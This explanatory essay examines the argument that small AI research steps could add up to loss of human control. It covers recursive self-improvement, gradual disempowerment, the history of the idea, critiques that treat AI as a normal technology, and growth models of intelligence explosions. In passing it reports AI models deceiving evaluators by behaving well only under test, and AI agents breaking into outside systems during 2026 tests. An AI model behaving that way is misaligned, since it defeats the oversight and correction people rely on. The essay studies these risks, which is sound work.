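# Losing Control of AI by Small Research Steps, and the Case for Limiting Certain Lines of Research Worldwide

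## The argument, where it came from and what it claims

The incremental argument about artificial intelligence is the claim that a series of small research advances, each acceptable on its own, can end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that have large effects on the world. Some researchers, campaigners and AI companies make this argument and conclude that countries should agree to limit particular lines of research, above all the use of AI to improve AI.

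Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building and running these models takes a great deal of processing power, called compute. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is easy to confuse with control, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) treats as the question of whether developers who built a system wrong can still fix it once it is running. Loss of control does the most harm when both alignment and control fail, so that the system pursues something its developers never intended and nobody can intervene.

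### The premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Most AI progress comes in small steps.
2. The steps add up or compound.
3. Nobody can say in advance which step crosses the line into loss of control.
4. Each step pays for whoever takes it, so no one stops alone.
5. The crossing may be irreversible.

Hence countries should set limits early, jointly, and on the lines of research that matter most.

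Premise 1 is a claim about how the field works. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defends it directly. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, developers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic doesn't count how much progress came from each kind of step, so the claim rests on the judgement of well-placed insiders. The premise matters because governments could watch for rare breakthroughs if the field depended on them, but a long run of repairs and enlargements gives no such signal.

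Small steps can add up to little, which is why the argument needs premise 2. Ten improvements of 10%, each measured against the starting point, double a quantity. If each builds on the one before, they multiply it by about 2.6, and the difference grows with further improvements. Russell and colleagues described one source of compounding: once a capability moves from the laboratory to commercial use, even a slight improvement is worth large sums, which draws more investment into research. Anthropic describes another, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building the next model. The company says this growth could stop if more data and compute don't produce good research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. It thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it can measure has levelled off yet. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a curve that flattens later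 can look exponential in its first half.

The line in premise 3 is a threshold, a word with two meanings in this debate. It can mean a level of capability or speed of progress beyond which the risk changes in kind, or the level at which a rule takes effect. A regulator who wants a rule to take effect before the danger begins has to set the legal threshold below the dangerous level. Without knowing where that level is, the regulator can't know how far below it to set the rule. Anthropic concedes that people may never manage to build the tools that would show whether misalignment is growing or shrinking as AI systems build their successors. There may also be no sharp line, with control weakening gradually instead. The argument would still apply in that case, but it would no longer make sense to ask which step crossed the line.

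Premise 4 is about competition. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that people at the company understand the risks well but expect other companies to behave irresponsibly, and so feel they must get there first. 刘 (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma: each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all stopped. Investment also encourages companies to continue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked laboratories that month to slow down voluntarily, while one company pursuing self-improving AI had already raised $650 million, according to 杨, in *AI面临失控？*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

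Countries face the same dilemma. *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (親松, 2026), a report for the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi, notes the fear that China would move ahead during any American slowdown, and quotes President Trump as more worried about failing to win the race. But it also reports that OpenAI deliberately delayed its next model in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. Companies sometimes slow down alone, at least for a while, so premise 4 is easier to defend if it says that no one stops alone for long.

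The usual source for premise 5 is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats advanced AI as a matter of national security. Engineers normally learn by building something, watching it fail and going back to a safer design. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this method would not work here, because a large test of fast AI-run research could itself be the disaster, and people who had lost control could not return to the earlier arrangement. They are reasoning about a case that has never happened. The premise is only that the crossing "may" be irreversible, so how much caution it justifies depends on how likely the reader thinks irreversibility is.

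Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that some lines of research matter more than others, or that people can tell which ones. They support acting early, because nobody can see the threshold or undo crossing it, and they support acting jointly because of competition. But if danger could come from any small step anywhere in the field, limits on a few lines of research would miss most of it. People who favour such limits therefore also need to show where the danger is concentrated, and whether they can do so depends on how control would be lost.

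### Two routes: feedback and dependence

One route is feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It begins with research automation, in which AI does a growing share of AI research and development while people still direct it. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. "Full" RSI needs no human direction.

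Descriptions of RSI differ on how much human involvement it allows. Anthropic's essay defines it as the ability of an AI system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Scientific American, reporting on the essay, described systems that do this "with little human input". The difference would matter a great deal in a treaty, because a ban on the fully autonomous kind would not cover a company that kept one person to approve each new model, however little that person understood.

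To illustrate the feedback route, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. On paper, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. The paper then assumes a far smaller effect, a tenfold speedup overall, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. The modest figure is sensible because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI made 90% of a project instantaneous and the other 10% stayed at human pace, the project would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it when AI began producing more code and human review became the bottleneck.

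The other route is dependence, in which people hand over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, until they cannot take them back. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that start with emails and administrative tasks, move on to running projects and departments, and end up managing supply chains too complicated for anyone to follow. Firms that refuse to use them lose to firms that do. Over time people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes like switching off a power grid, possible but ruinous. No AI has to seize control or be smarter than everyone for this to happen. A broader version of this idea is called gradual disempowerment.

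Dependence fits the idea of small steps better than feedback does, since every step is an ordinary decision to save time or money. But limits on AI research would do less to prevent dependence, because the people taking the steps are mostly managers, officials and generals, who could go on handing decisions to the systems they already have. Rules about which decisions must stay with people would address the problem more directly. Feedback does support limits on research, because it fills a gap in the argument by explaining where danger is concentrated. The danger is concentrated in automating AI research, since progress there speeds up progress in every other line.

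The routes can also occur together in one company. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes to its code, much of which AI wrote. This speeds up AI research and also hands over to AI some judgements that engineers used to make.

Hendrycks and colleagues add a case that fits neither route, in which one person deliberately releases a capable AI without safeguards. Small research steps might make such a system possible, but a single act would cause the loss of control.

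### Early statements

Worry about dependence on machines is much older than computers. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, compared the development of machines, from the lever and the pulley onward, to the evolution of living things. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them," Butler wrote in a passage reproduced by History of Information, and he thought the outcome was only a question of time. His argument is incremental and involves no sudden jump. His proposed remedy was to destroy every machine.

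The idea of a threshold came from the mathematician John von Neumann. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his 1949 lectures, in which he described a critical size for machines that build other machines. Machines below that size can produce only simpler ones, while a machine above it can produce something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". Von Neumann was describing how machines might reproduce, and the passage doesn't mention people losing control of them, but later discussion of the subject has kept his idea that change is slow up to a point and rapid after it.

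Alan Turing joined the two subjects in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. The passage, which Muehlhauser also quotes, describes a quick overtaking that is closer to a jump than to a long series of steps, although "at some stage" leaves the moment when machines take control as vague as premise 3 does.

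The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the most careful of the early incremental arguments in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His argument required only that machines be fast, not that they become more intelligent than people. People might understand in principle everything a machine does, but too late, after it has finished. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls because they can't sense their body's position. In the same way, people could have a working off switch but lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

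Wiener also gave the real example of draughts-playing programs, which could by then learn to beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and had thus already escaped their makers' "completely effective control". Nothing was at stake, and losing a game is far from losing control in the sense used here. But the example shows that a designer can write every rule of a learning program and still fail to foresee its play. Wiener treated machine dominance as a matter of degree, writing that it would come "nearer and nearer" as machines grew more efficient. He ended the article by discussing the pace of science, and rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better the result.

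The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who developed it in two stages. Good (1962) started with small steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more, they could build a "baby Newton". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. At that point, science would develop far faster than it ever had.

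The better-known version appeared three years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition appears in the longer quotation that Gizmodo prints.

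Good's 1965 argument assumes the jump, since it begins with a machine already far better than any human. A machine that can design a better machine produces an explosion only if each improvement does not become too much harder to find than the last, and Good did not supply the growth equations needed to examine that condition. His 1962 version is closer to what people argue now, in which cheap, ordinary improvements lead up to a threshold where the feedback begins. He allowed then that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and guessed that all this would happen by 1978. In 1965 he forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine. These failures count against anyone's confidence about timing, but they are weaker evidence against the mechanism, which does not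 depend on a date.

Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. People can therefore use the same mechanism to argue for haste or restraint, depending on what they expect the machine to do and what other dangers they expect it to prevent.

Competition between countries entered the argument soon afterwards. In 1966 a writer named Cade, quoted by Muehlhauser, argued that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly dominate the world. Cade thought this alone guaranteed that someone would eventually try to build one, and that other nations would then have to choose between handing their own decisions to a machine and submitting to a country that had done so. This argument, made sixty years before the current race, combines premise 4 with the dependence route.

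### Restraint on one line of research, and a pause of everything

People who accept the argument still disagree about how much to stop, and Butler's demand to destroy every machine is the extreme position. Research restraint is an agreed limit on a named line of research, which may last for years or for good while the rest of the field carries on. A pause is a temporary halt to all frontier AI development, with stated conditions for starting and ending it. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause, and says a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.

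Restraint gives up fewer benefits than a pause, because useful work continues. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks developers to give up self-improving AI but go on building specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The boundary is hard to draw, however. A coding assistant that repairs a shop's website can also repair the software that trains the next model, so a ban on AI that improves AI has to separate two uses of one tool. Ralston's own proposal shows how the boundary can move, because it also treats general superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability across the board, as something people can do without. A rule against that would stop much of what frontier laboratories are trying to build. A pause on all frontier development avoids some of this sorting, but it gives up the benefits of that development along with the risks.

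Both need verification, which means checking that a party is keeping an agreement, using methods the other parties trust. Some people who fear losing control of AI still reject limits on research because they doubt that compliance could be verified. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if anyone starts fully automated AI research at full speed, they will probably lose control of it. But they dismiss a voluntary moratorium because they think armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They would rather have states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far.

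## General reasoning: why small steps might cross a line unseen

The incremental argument is a slippery-slope argument. Logic textbooks usually list such arguments among the fallacies, but they also describe some as reasonable. For the incremental argument to be reasonable, its proponents have to identify something that leads people from each step to the next.

### What makes a slope slippery

Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, sets out the parts of a slippery slope argument. Someone considers a first action, which would lead to a second, a third and eventually a catastrophe. Forces that Walton calls "drivers" push her along the sequence, which passes through a grey zone with no exact edges. She can stop before reaching the grey zone, but at some unknowable point inside it she loses the ability to stop. The conclusion is that she should not take the first action.

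Walton's model case is a father warning his daughter about heroin. Pleasure drives the early doses, and withdrawal drives the later ones. Nobody can say which dose will make a particular person dependent, which makes the warning stronger. But the warning persuades mainly because doctors have seen these drivers in many people. Nobody has yet watched a society develop advanced AI, so evidence of drivers in AI development has to come from comparisons and from the steps taken so far.

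The fact that nobody can say which AI advance would cross the line is no reason to expect a crossing unless something keeps the advances coming. The ancient paradox of the heap is similar. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, so it seems that a single grain must be a heap too. But a heap shrinks to one grain only if someone keeps removing grains, and nothing forces anyone to do that.

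In practice, many slippery-slope arguments leave out the intermediate steps. When Britain allowed babies with genetic material from three people in 2015, critics called it a first step towards designer babies, and *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean approving others. Walton regards this exchange as a stalemate until the critics supply the missing steps.

Walton's scheme has one person deciding whether to start, whereas AI research has many participants and started decades ago. A definition from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh fits AI research better. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later take one you oppose. Under this definition, the company that takes an early step and the company that crosses the line can be different.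 The later decision doesn't have to be inevitable either, so the dispute is about probabilities.

Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen, including changed public attitudes and political momentum, and finds only two of them fairly plausible. A register would make confiscation easier, since the government would know which houses to search, and it could supply legal grounds for the searches. The drivers in AI research also need to be sorted by how plausible they are.

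An official's assurance that one measure won't lead to another is weak evidence that it won't. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh quotes a Princeton health official who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope from keeping minors away from cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later banned smoking in restaurants, taverns and other places open to the public. This doesn't prove that the first measure caused the second, since opinion about smoking was changing anyway.

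Fear of a slippery slope can also do harm. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, Hugh LaFollette accepts that some slippery slope arguments are cogent but would keep them out of moral and political debate, because people mostly use them to defend the status quo by making change frightening. Volokh notes that people may block a useful step only because they fear a later one, and suggests that a firm limit on later steps can make them willing to accept the useful one. For AI, an enforceable limit on fully automated research might make people more willing to accept partial automation. This is a better argument for research restraint than "never take the first step", because the first steps were taken long ago.

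### Four possible drivers

Competition is the most commonly cited driver. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that hand more control to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor respond in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that competition also eroded safety in American steamboats, meatpacking and garment factories, until regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. They add that the cautious Waymo now leads in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

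These precedents show that governments can weaken competitive pressure, but in each case a regulator had authority over the competitors. Rival states have no such regulator, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

Sunk investment is a weak driver if it only makes people reluctant to admit a loss, because new managers can accept the loss and stop. It is stronger when past spending makes the next step easier, as the gun register does for confiscation. A company that already owns a data centre pays only the running costs of training another model in it, so a step that would be too expensive from scratch becomes worth taking. Spending also gives people a stake in continuing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have reason to oppose some regulation to protect future profits.

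Of the four drivers, growing reliance is the most like heroin, because each step makes it harder to go back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions bypass human judgement because they see it as an expensive bottleneck, and become less able to exercise it each time they do. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the decline can begin before the technology works, because people who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to train for it.

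The remaining cause is that standards drift after earlier steps do no harm. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* describes slippery slopes in law and policy as slopes of arguments, in which the justification for one action leads to the next. A company can reuse the justification "the last model did no harm" for every new model. Volokh adds that busy people reasonably ignore small changes, and that anyone who objects risks looking petty or extreme.

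A run of harmless steps can be good evidence of safety, however, depending on the kind of risk. Suppose people know that a threshold lies somewhere in the next 100 steps, and that each step is equally likely to be the one that crosses it. The chance of crossing is 1% at the first step but 10% after 90 harmless steps, because only ten remain. Now suppose instead that every step carries the same chance of disaster, and that people begin with no idea how large it is. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the risk of the next step after 90 harmless ones at 1 in 92, and this estimate keeps falling as harmless steps accumulate.

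The alarming case assumes that a threshold certainly exists within those 100 steps. If people think there is an even chance that no threshold exists, the risk of crossing one rises only from 0.5% at the first step to about 1% at the last. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on how strong the reasons are for believing in a threshold.

### The unknown threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to advanced AI, give reasons why small steps might cross a line unseen in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see a decent chance that AI will get out of control once it can automate all of AI research. This could happen quietly in a laboratory, with no earlier accident to warn anyone.

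Yudkowsky and Soares liken humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in the dark and fog. Their main comparison is with chimpanzees. They write that chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains but about a quarter of the size, and that human brains have no extra module for being very smart. An observer looking only at the brains on the smooth path between the two would struggle to tell which ones belonged to a species that would walk on the Moon. AI engineers are in a similar position, because they can't predict a new model's specific abilities before running it.

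The comparison between humans and chimpanzees supports the idea that a gradual change in a mechanism can have disproportionately large effects. It can't show that AI has a threshold, or how near one is. It is a single case, picked because the outcome was dramatic. It also depends on brain size accounting for most of the difference between the two species. If their brains also differ in wiring or development, the path between them is less smooth than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

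People with brains much like ours lived for most of the species' history without writing or cities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that modern humans are powerful because of their knowledge and tools rather than their biology. On this view, humans took many thousands of years to become powerful after crossing the biological threshold, with plenty of visible signs along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an AI wouldn't need those years, because it starts with the knowledge that people have already written down. Both points seem right, and they leave open how quickly a capable AI could gain power.

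Narayanan and Kapoor also object to ranking species by intelligence, since intelligence is poorly defined and doesn't fit on a single scale. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that size has the same problem. A very long, thin snake is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. This reply works for very large gaps in intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will become that much more intelligent than people.

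Developers have more evidence than someone looking at brains, because they test how their models behave. But they can't measure how far they are from a dangerous threshold, as the physicists who built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, could. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people must act before they are certain, which is true of most serious risks. How much people should give up depends on how likely such a threshold is and what would be lost by stopping, and we can't estimate either from ignorance alone.

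### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of the dependence route, in which people lose control through ordinary decisions to delegate to AI. Their argument does not require a sharp threshold beyond which control is suddenly lost.

The paper starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state mostly serve people, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought. The paper argues that this unintended influence is probably the more important of the two, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

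In the economy, shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. When the paper appeared, consumer spending made up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output had stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, wages dwindle, and so does consumers' influence over what companies produce. Companies would also let AI choose investments and suppliers.

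Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a belief could be. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to cultural material could remove that limit. As a small early example, the paper describes "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

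Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of public education and political rights, and they note that even a dictator's police can refuse an order. To show what happens without this need, they cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated police would be in a similar position. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians who passed them.

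The comparison with rentier states is the most concrete evidence in the paper, and it suggests a tendency with exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive a windfall. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own government, unlike the people the paper describes.

The three systems might not correct one another. Governments could redistribute income if wages collapsed, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies growing rich from AI could spend money on shaping law and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. And where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI would pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

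The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer decide much, or absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses put those resources to more profitable use. Neither requires misalignment in the usual sense, since every AI system could do what its operator asked while people as a whole lost influence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds a useful test: disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that influence could shrink, but a weaker one that nobody could restore it, because that depends on how people would react.

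Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises this part of the paper, arguing that the paper's feedback loops only make matters worse. Society then slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be unusual in history. In Jedlička's view, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course, so more futures are possible than the paper allows.

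The criticism is fair about emphasis, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They argue that the economic pressure to adopt AI would also weaken the politics and culture people would use to resist it. Jedlička's point makes a smooth loss of control less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and it raises another danger, major social conflict before the technology arrives.

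*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic, arguing that gradual disempowerment would happen in the open, whereas an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late to respond. People would understand gradual disempowerment far better once it began than they can today, and could use AI to help them respond, as long as the AI was not severely misaligned. Aligned AI might even increase human control, because human decision-makers can be selfish and incompetent. This argument is persuasive about the early stages, but less so about later ones, when people would be relying on AI advice to decide whether they rely too much on AI.

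Other critics suggest that people who lose their wages could live on shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not become destitute, so the example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

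Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be as important as electricity and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that greater capability automatically leads to greater power. A new AI method affects the world only after people build products with it, decide to use them and reorganise their work, and each stage takes time. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

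Where errors are dangerous, adoption is slower still. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The program AlphaZero improved at chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, by driving, collecting data and updating the software, but this took over two decades because no one could let them crash freely in order to learn.

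This matters for the incremental argument because it means that people grant AI systems power in steps. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with a factory. Besides approving every action or giving the AI good values, people can also audit a system, limit its access to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, or install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

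*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same two authors, applies this to self-improving AI. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in laws, organisations and the physical world, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, and people can intervene at many points during deployment.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenges the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent. Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, describes many AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating, designing a part or testing software. Some services would help build better ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself or pursuing long-term goals. People would choose which services to combine. If this is right, AI could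 rapidly improve AI while people stay in control. However, commercial pressure has since favoured general-purpose agents, and even if every service worked as instructed, people could still end up in a world they don't know how to run. Drexler's account therefore addresses the fear of AI turning against people better than it addresses the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on research can also be a slippery slope. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say that keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading would require ever stronger measures, because rivals can match the leading models within months. A government might begin by restricting what companies release, then restrict models that anyone can download, and eventually control what researchers may publish. They favour resilience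 instead, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids, which helps wherever an attack comes from.

Critics of limits, like supporters, need to explain why one small step would lead to the next, and they point to the steady spread of capabilities. But the history they cite includes steps that were later reversed. The US government restricted encryption software, sought access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, before court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back.

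The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the slowest adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, individual doctors began consulting ChatGPT, and in one study 76% of them had used it for clinical decisions. It adds that AI laboratories face hardly any of the usual barriers to adoption, since they are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure how intensively people use AI. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Neither figure measures how often people act on an AI's answer without checking it, which matters most for control.

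### Whether small steps allow correction

The normal-technology view implies that a series of small steps is safer than a jump. Each step reveals some mistakes while they are still easy to fix, so people can correct them before going further. Most engineering works like this. The incremental argument would be a bad one if it were an objection to small steps in themselves, since larger steps would give even less warning.

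The reply is that people can correct an error only if they can see it, have time to act before the damage spreads or becomes permanent, and still have the power to act. Gradual disempowerment would erode that power.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show how much visibility matters. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes. Automated trading was one suspected cause, and new curbs on trading followed. Any harm from social media came more slowly, and researchers still dispute how much of it to blame on recommendation algorithms. Regulators have done much less about it. The contrast counts against the idea that gradual change is easier to correct.

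An AI that behaved well only while people were testing it would hide the error completely. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that better AI also helps detect deception and that developers can examine the inside of a model. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less confident that anyone can foresee what a new model will do.

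Small steps can come quickly. Suppose a government takes two years to respond to a new danger. If AI capability doubles every year, the response arrives when systems are four times as capable as those that prompted it. If capability doubles every six months, they are sixteen times as capable. The individual steps could be equally small in both cases. The AI Futures Project compares this to Mount Everest, whose face has no sudden jump from one millimetre to the next but is still so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

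Part of this disagreement is about values, including how much benefit people should give up to avoid a danger they can't measure. But much of it rests on facts that people can check, such as how fast AI research is accelerating, whether tests catch bad behaviour before deployment, and whether organisations that hand work to AI can still do it themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment can also be checked, and it already looks doubtful as a general rule because AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. If the most consequential use of AI is research inside the laboratories that build it, slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers much less protection.

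## Mathematical models of research that feeds on itself

Economists have since supplied the growth equations that Good's 1965 argument lacked. Most adapt Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth, replacing technology in general with AI software.

### The feedback equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute. Let L stand for research effort, which at first means human researchers. Leaving out a constant, the speed of progress is:

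dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^c

The exponent c describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If c is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If c is lower they gain less, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage improvement per year:

growth rate = L^c / A^b

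If b is above zero, every improvement makes the next percentage gain harder, so a fixed group of human researchers would make slower progress over time. Past data on software are consistent with this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that historical estimates show no self-sustaining acceleration unless another feedback loop adds to the research effort.

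AI that does the research would be such a loop. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of L gives:

growth rate = A^c / A^b = A^(c−b)

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. Economists usually compare them using the ratio r = c/b, called the "returns to research effort". Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1, much as the neutron multiplication factor determines whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out.

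Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If c is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take about 46 months in total. If c is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last.

| r | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 13 days | about 3 years |
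| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 14 months | 39 months | 26 years | about 15 years |

The three cases look similar at first. The third doubling ends after 16 months in the fastest case, 18 in the middle one and 22 in the slowest. Someone with rough measurements could easily fail to tell a runaway from a fizzle for well over a year, which somewhat supports the claim that nobody would see the line being crossed.

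The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If c is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last, and the whole series takes 90 months instead of 46.

Even with r below 1, a large speed-up is possible, because handing research to AI could cause a sudden jump in L. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of that jump. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI model uses roughly 500,000 to do one day of a human researcher's work. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models, that is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. With r at 0.7, progress would speed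 up suddenly and then gradually slow.

### Why the infinite end point is an artefact

Taken literally, the equation with r at 1.2 makes software infinitely good after 46 months. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that the equation treats every tiny improvement as if it went straight back into research. In practice, a developer has to train a new model, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time.

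In the example above, the sixth doubling would take three months, about as long as a large training run takes now. After that, doublings could keep getting shorter only if training became faster or each new model brought more than one doubling. Ord proves that if the generation time has any minimum, A stays finite at every date, since a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. A can still grow faster than exponentially.

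Ord illustrates the point with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computer speed doubles after two years. AI researchers running on the faster machines then need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on, so speed reaches infinity after four years. This requires the time per generation to shrink to zero, which is unrealistic because new chip factories take time to build.

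Software efficiency also has a limit. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that between 6 and 16 tenfold gains in efficiency remain after AI takes over AI research. At the recent pace, those gains would take 6 to 16 years.

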